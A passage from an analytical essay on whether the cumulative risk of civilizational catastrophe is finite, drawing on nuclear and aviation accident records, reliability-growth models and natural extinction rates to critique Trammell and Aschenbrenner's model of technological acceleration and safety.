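| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, constant rate | 6.7 meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years | infinite |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, time trend | falling 11% a year, to 0.32 per 10,000 by 2011 | finite |

The last two rows are based on the same ten meltdowns, but their estimates for 2011 differ by a factor of about 20. Adding Fukushima raises the estimate by 8 percent in the constant-rate model, more than triples it in the model with a trend, and increases it tenfold in a third model that gives recent years more weight.

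Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. The International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish a historical list of accidents, so researchers rely on other people's lists. Sovacool's includes 54 accidents in the United States, where about 15 would be expected if American reactors had accidents at the same rate per reactor-year as those in other countries. American reactors may be more dangerous, or American accidents may be more likely to become public. Definitions also differ. Rose and Sweeting count only four core meltdowns, because they leave out experimental reactors and those that made material for weapons. Even if the rate was constant, four meltdowns in 14,766 reactor-years are consistent with rates from one per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548.

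Engineers also calculate the risk of a meltdown from the ways a reactor's parts could fail. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report that these estimates fell in the United States between 1992 and 2005, but this is weak evidence that the hazard fell. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) found no agreement even on the present level of hazard. For 400 reactors, past events suggest a major accident every 25 years, whereas engineering estimates suggest one every 2,500 years. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that unrealistic assumptions bias the calculations downward, and that nobody can directly observe a reactor's propensity for core damage.

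The frequency of all accidents may also be a poor guide to the worst ones. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of an accident was much lower after 1980 than before, but extremely costly accidents became a larger share of the total. Fukushima accounts for about 60 percent of the damage in their database. They suggest that the industry's response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. If that can happen, we can infer little about κ for catastrophes from a high κ for ordinary accidents.

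### A falling average with constant hazards

The average hazard across a group of systems can fall even if none of them becomes safer. Suppose each system has a constant hazard h, but h is higher for some than for others. The more dangerous systems tend to fail first, so the survivors are increasingly those that were safer from the start. *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) explains the falling average this way.

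If the hazards follow a gamma distribution, with density proportional to h^(c−1)e^(−τh), the share of systems that survive to date t is the average of e^(−ht):

S(t) = (1 + t/τ)^(−c).

The average hazard among the survivors is the rate at which this share shrinks, −S′/S, or

c/(τ + t).

The average hazard falls as 1/t at late dates, which is the boundary case κ = 1. For example, if c = 1 and τ = 20 centuries, it starts at 0.05 per century.

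| Centuries elapsed | Share surviving | Survivors' average hazard per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 60 | 25% | 0.0125 |
| 140 | 12.5% | 0.00625 |

No system has changed, though from the last column alone they would seem to have become eight times safer. The same calculation applies to a single civilization that doesn't know its own hazard. Its best estimate of that hazard falls the longer it survives, even though the hazard stays the same.

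No mixture of constant positive hazards can pass the convergence test, because every system eventually fails. But over a limited period, the average hazard can fall much faster than 1/t. If half the systems were extremely dangerous and the rest nearly safe, the average would drop steeply while the dangerous ones failed and then level off. A steep decline in a short record therefore doesn't prove that individual systems became safer.

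Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers by their aviation safety records, and in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the third tier as in the first. A shift in traffic toward safer countries would therefore lower the world average even if no airline improved. But risk in the third tier also fell by about half, so such a shift can't explain the whole decline. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators. Some of these improve with technology, but others may improve at a pace that doesn't depend on it, so even a reliable κ for aviation wouldn't show how an acceleration would affect safety.

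### Learning from accidents

Airlines and reactor operators learned much of what they know from accidents. Quanterion's *Models Commonly Used to Measure Reliability Growth* describes similar learning in machine testing, where reliability grows because engineers make at least some corrections as failures occur. Wheatley and colleagues give examples from nuclear power. After a loss of control at an experimental reactor in Idaho, designers had to ensure that rising power would slow the chain reaction. The Windscale fire of 1957 led to multiple barriers against radioactive releases, and Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency procedures.

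People cannot make such corrections after an existential catastrophe. To see how much this matters, suppose that a technology causes accidents at a rate of 0.05 per century, and that people learn enough from each accident to halve the rate. The average wait is 20 centuries for the first accident, 40 more for the second and 80 more for the third. If each accident happens after exactly the average wait, the rate drops to 0.025 after 20 centuries, 0.0125 after 60 and 0.00625 after 140. These numbers match the table above, and the rate again falls roughly as 1/t.

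If the first accident destroys civilization, nobody can learn from it, so the hazard stays at 0.05 per century for as long as civilization survives, and κ is zero. A record of recoverable accidents could therefore yield an estimate of κ = 1 even though the learning it reflects does nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

People can still learn from smaller disasters and near misses. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses precursors, events that could have led to core damage, to estimate how often such damage occurs. A government could study laboratory leaks or false nuclear alarms in the same way. This works only if the smaller events share the catastrophe's causes and people can correct those causes in time. It would help less against a danger that gave no warning, such as a new pathogen far deadlier than any before it.

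### What a finite record can't show

Even a long and accurate record covers only the beginning of the curve, whereas the convergence test depends on the distant future. Reliability models illustrate the problem. *The Use of Cuckoo Search in Estimating the Parameters of Software Reliability* (2013) describes a power-law model and an exponential one. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) describes a model of a Los Alamos supercomputer in which the failure rate falls toward a positive floor. Total failures approach a ceiling in the exponential model and grow without limit in the other two, but over a short period all three can look much the same.

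The nuclear record shows how far such models can diverge. In Rose and Sweeting's fit to Sovacool's list, the accident rate after the early 1960s falls almost exponentially with cumulative experience. If that continued, there would be only about 80 more accidents in total. The power law with κ = 0.18 gives nearly the same rates in 1963 and 2010 but allows infinitely many more accidents. After ten times as much operation, which would take today's fleet about 300 years, it predicts an accident rate more than 700 times as high as the exponential does.

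A floor would be just as hard to detect. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attribute 95 percent of nuclear risk to external factors. Practice at running reactors doesn't make earthquakes rarer, though better designs can reduce the danger from them. In aviation, Barnett says that the risk keeps falling, even though people might expect some irreducible level. But if there were a floor at one death per billion boardings, the worldwide risk wouldn't reach it for about another 55 years at the present rate of improvement, and until then the record could look the same as if there were no floor.

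## What an infinite total means for a finite future

No accident record is long enough to show whether a hazard passes the convergence test, so it matters how much depends on the answer. In the earlier case with a fixed safety schedule, where α = 1, b = 2 and the hazard starts at 0.05 per century, cumulative risk is finite if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise. With k = 0.9 it is 0.5, and an acceleration to k̃ = 1.1 makes it infinite.

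| Years from now | Survival with k = 0.9 | Survival with k̃ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| 1,000 | 89.9% | 87.3% |
| 10,000 | 83.1% | 74.6% |
| 870,000 | 74.2% | 47.8% |
| 100 million | 68.8% | 22.5% |
| For ever | 60.7% | 0 |

The acceleration is harmful at every date, but the difference takes thousands of years to become large. On the faster path, the chance of survival stays above 10 percent for about 3 billion years.

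Suppose two hazards start at the same level and fall with exponents 1 + d and 1 − d, equally far above and below the threshold of 1. By date T, the second has accumulated (1+T)^d times as much risk as the first. With d = 0.1, as here, this ratio is 1.6 after 10,000 years and 2.5 after 870,000 years, and it would take a trillion years to reach 10.

Over a finite period, crossing the threshold between a finite and an infinite total has no special effect. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the chance of surviving 870,000 years by 16 percentage points, although the total is finite at both values. Raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 crosses the threshold but lowers the chance by less than 3 points. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.3 lowers the chance by 38 points, although the total is infinite at both values.

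### Natural extinction

The horizon of 870,000 years comes from a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who use this figure, say it is based on long-run data on natural catastrophes and the typical survival rate of other mammal species.

The record of our own lineage gives a similar bound. If the natural hazard were a constant h per year, the chance of surviving N years would be e^(−hN). The genus *Homo* has existed for roughly two million years. At a hazard of 1 in 870,000 per year, a lineage would have only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, so a much higher hazard is hard to reconcile with our survival. However, this evidence is weaker than it seems, because any species that examines its own past will find that it survived. Data on other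 mammals help because biologists can count the species that died out. Both figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower.

A natural hazard that never falls toward zero, however small, makes cumulative risk infinite on every path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid this by counting only human-made catastrophes in the hazard rate. Natural risk enters their economic model only as a possible part of the planner's discount rate. In their simulation, the discount rate is 2 percent a year, more than 17,000 times the upper limit on natural risk.

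They also ignore the possibility that technology could protect us from natural catastrophes, and say that including it would only strengthen their results. The wiki entry *State vs. step risk* describes natural risks as typically state risks, so reaching the protective technology sooner would reduce them. But such technology can also create dangers. Harris gives Ord's example of asteroid deflection, which miners and armies would probably use too, and which might make asteroid strikes more likely. The stakes are small either way, since natural risk adds up to at most 1.1 percent over 10,000 years.

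Once we include natural extinction, the useful question is whether a human-made catastrophe comes first. Let n be the natural hazard and S(t) the probability of avoiding a human-made catastrophe until date t. The chance that nature comes first is

∫₀^∞ n e^(−nt) S(t) dt.

With n at 1 in 870,000 per year, a numerical calculation gives about 75 percent for k = 0.9 and 51 percent for k̃ = 1.1. If the natural hazard were ten times lower, the figures would be 72 and 38 percent. The acceleration still does serious harm, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 61 percent and zero.

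### Life expectancy when catastrophe is certain

A zero probability of surviving forever does not determine how long civilization is likely to last. In the comments on Harris's summary, titotal considers a world where the risk is 20 percent in every century, which gives an expected future worth four centuries like the present one. Permanently halving the risk to 10 percent raises this to nine, although cumulative risk is infinite in both cases.

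If the risk is 20 percent in every century, halving it for only one century raises the expected value from 4 centuries to 4.5. If the risk is 2 percent in every century, halving it once raises the expected value from 49 centuries to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases because the more dangerous world gets a larger reduction in risk but has a shorter expected future.

An acceleration can also shorten life expectancy without changing the infinite total, because it brings a more dangerous era closer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier case with a relative risk aversion γ of 0.5, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year and life expectancy at about 200 years. If technology had stopped at its 1949 level, the hazard would have stayed at or below 0.024 percent a year, and life expectancy would have been at least 4,200 years.

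In this model, a permanent rise in the growth rate also lowers the long-run hazard, because the planner values a faster-growing future more and protects it better. At 4 percent growth, the hazard settles at 0.33 percent a year instead of 0.5. Once it settles, life expectancy is 300 years, though civilization reaches that point sooner.

When the hazard falls over time, life expectancy can be a misleading average. On the path with k̃ = 1.1 and no natural risk, civilization has an even chance of lasting about 600,000 years, but its life expectancy is about 610 billion years. A small chance of an extremely long future accounts for nearly all of the average. With k = 1, life expectancy is infinite even though catastrophe is certain.

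Natural extinction removes this problem because it limits how much the distant future can contribute. With a natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 per year, life expectancy is about 650,000 years for k = 0.9 and 450,000 for k̃ = 1.1.

Life expectancy also weights every century equally. Harris describes Thorstad's analysis of a world that keeps improving, where each century is worth more than the last but is less likely to have anyone alive to enjoy it. If the risk is 20 percent per century and each century is worth 25 percent more than the last, the two effects cancel and every future century has the same expected value. The sum is therefore infinite, even though catastrophe is eventually certain.

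### Short and long horizons

People who care mainly about the near future have little reason to ask whether the total is finite. Suppose someone discounts the future by 2 percent a year and values every year of civilization equally before discounting. Accelerating from k = 0.9 to 1.1 then adds enough risk to reduce the value of the future by about 0.1 percent. If consumption rises in proportion to technology, people fifty years from now would be about 8 percent richer. If a year of life is worth four times annual consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, this gain is worth about 2 percent of a year of life to each person in that year, so someone with this discount rate would accept the acceleration.

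This reverses the pattern in the model where danger depends only on technology. In that model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down, while concern for the long term favours speed. With a fixed safety schedule, the long-term harms are larger, and people who discount the future heavily may be the ones who want to speed up.

The present hazard still matters under discounting. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers place on existing lives, about $10 million each. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he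 models, spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

The starting hazard in the examples here, 0.05 per century, also comes to 1 percent over two decades. Jones's argument would therefore apply equally to k = 0.9 and k̃ = 1.1.

A more patient evaluator can weight each future year by the probability that civilization survives to see it. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it "uncontroversial to discount later periods for reasons of uncertainty". The survival probability already discounts for human-made catastrophes, so adding a further discount for the same danger would count it twice.

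Even someone who values only the very long run shouldn't rank paths only by the chance of surviving forever. Suppose one civilization faces a constant hazard of 1 in 10 million per year and another follows the path with k = 0.99. The first has no chance of surviving forever and the second has a 0.7 percent chance. But the first has a 92 percent chance of surviving 870,000 years, compared with 65 percent for the second. Natural extinction will probably end both eventually, so a better measure is the chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe until then, which clearly favours the first.

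Safety work can also improve this measure when the total remains infinite. On the path with k̃ = 1.1, halving the hazard throughout the first century would reduce cumulative risk by about 0.018. This would raise the probability of surviving to any later date by about 1.8 percent, even though catastrophe is eventually certain.

### Uncertain exponents

We don't know the exponents, so we have to average the probability of survival over the values they might have. Using the average exponent instead can give a very different answer. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.9 or 1.1. The chances of surviving forever are then 90.5 percent, 60.7 percent and zero, which average to about 50 percent. The average exponent is 0.83, which would give a 74 percent chance.

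Averaging cumulative risk is also wrong. One of the three totals is infinite, so the average is infinite too, which would suggest that survival is impossible.

Now suppose an acceleration adds 0.3 to whichever exponent is correct. The possible values become 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. Only an exponent of 0.8 allows long-run survival, with a probability of 78 percent, so the overall probability of survival falls from 50 to 26 percent. Using the average exponent, which rises to 1.13, would greatly overstate the harm, because the calculated probability would fall from 74 percent to zero.

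If technology itself makes the world safer, the same acceleration raises the chance of survival. Let α = −1 and b = 0, so that the hazard is inversely proportional to technology, and suppose k is equally likely to be 0.9, 1.1 or 1.5. The three possible hazard curves are identical to the ones above, so the overall chance of surviving forever is again 50 percent. But adding 0.3 to k now raises that chance to 87 percent.

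The next table compares the two mechanisms over different periods. The last column gives the result for someone who thinks they are equally likely.

| Horizon | No acceleration | Acceleration, technology dangerous | Acceleration, technology protective | Acceleration, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 83.0% | 68.6% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| 870,000 years | 70.9% | 36.6% | 87.9% | 62.2% |
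| For ever | 50.4% | 26.0% | 86.7% | 56.3% |

With even odds, the acceleration raises the chance of surviving forever by 6 percentage points but lowers the chance of surviving 870,000 years by 9 percentage points. It is beneficial only over periods longer than about a billion years.

The reason is that one of the three baseline cases has no chance of surviving forever. The acceleration can give it a chance if technology is protective, but can't make it any worse if technology is dangerous. Over 870,000 years, though, the same case has a 48 percent chance of survival without the acceleration, which falls to 1 percent with it if technology is dangerous.

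The break-even odds for the acceleration therefore depend on the time horizon. The acceleration is worthwhile if the chance that technology is the dangerous kind is below about 60 percent when judged by survival forever, or below about 33 percent when judged by survival over 870,000 years.

This weakens Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that acceleration helps if advanced technology eventually makes the world safe and makes no difference otherwise. The argument is correct about the chance that catastrophe ever happens. But if technology never makes the world safe, acceleration can still bring catastrophe forward by hundreds of thousands of years, and anyone unsure which case we are in should count that loss.

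### Whether the thresholds are artefacts

A commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post about his first draft asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years, when discussions of AI usually concern the next 20 to 100. The commenter pointed out that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years.

Critics of the 2020 draft thought it should change people's views only slightly, because other equally reasonable assumptions could lead to different conclusions. They also thought the model might still describe society in 500 years, since it isn't closely fitted to how society is organized today. But the convergence test matters only over periods much longer than 500 years.

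The power laws are also largely a matter of convenience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calibrate their hazard function using an estimate of the returns to safety spending, but they admit that this estimate "tells us nothing" about whether exponents such as β are constant in general.

The best defence of the thresholds is that some of the conclusions hold without power laws. For the wider class of hazard functions in their appendix, and almost any steadily rising technology path, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find that acceleration under optimal policy never lowers the probability of surviving forever. They still make the strong assumption that γ is constant and above 1 at every level of wealth. They also say that if plausible models overturn their result, only empirical evidence can settle the questions this raises.

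We can test the two readings by capping technology in the original example at 1,000 times its present level. Technology reaches the cap after about 215,000 years with k = 0.9 and about 53,000 years with k̃ = 1.1. After that, the hazard falls as (1+t)^(−2) on both paths, because only the safety schedule is still changing. Cumulative risk is now finite on both, and the probability of surviving forever is 75 percent with k = 0.9 and 59 percent with k̃ = 1.1.

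The threshold has disappeared, but the acceleration still lowers the chance of survival by 16 percentage points. A small minimum hazard, such as natural extinction, also removes the threshold by making both totals infinite. In this example, at least, the faster path remains more dangerous even without a threshold between finite and infinite totals, because technology still gets ahead of safeguards that improve on their own schedule.

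The size of the effect is less robust, and an infinite total is a poor guide to it. If k̃ is 2 in the original example, without a limit on technology, the hazard stays at 0.05 per century and catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 1,400 years. If k̃ is 1.1, reaching that point takes about 600,000 years. A government deciding whether to slow down would need to know which case it faced, and the convergence test doesn't distinguish them.
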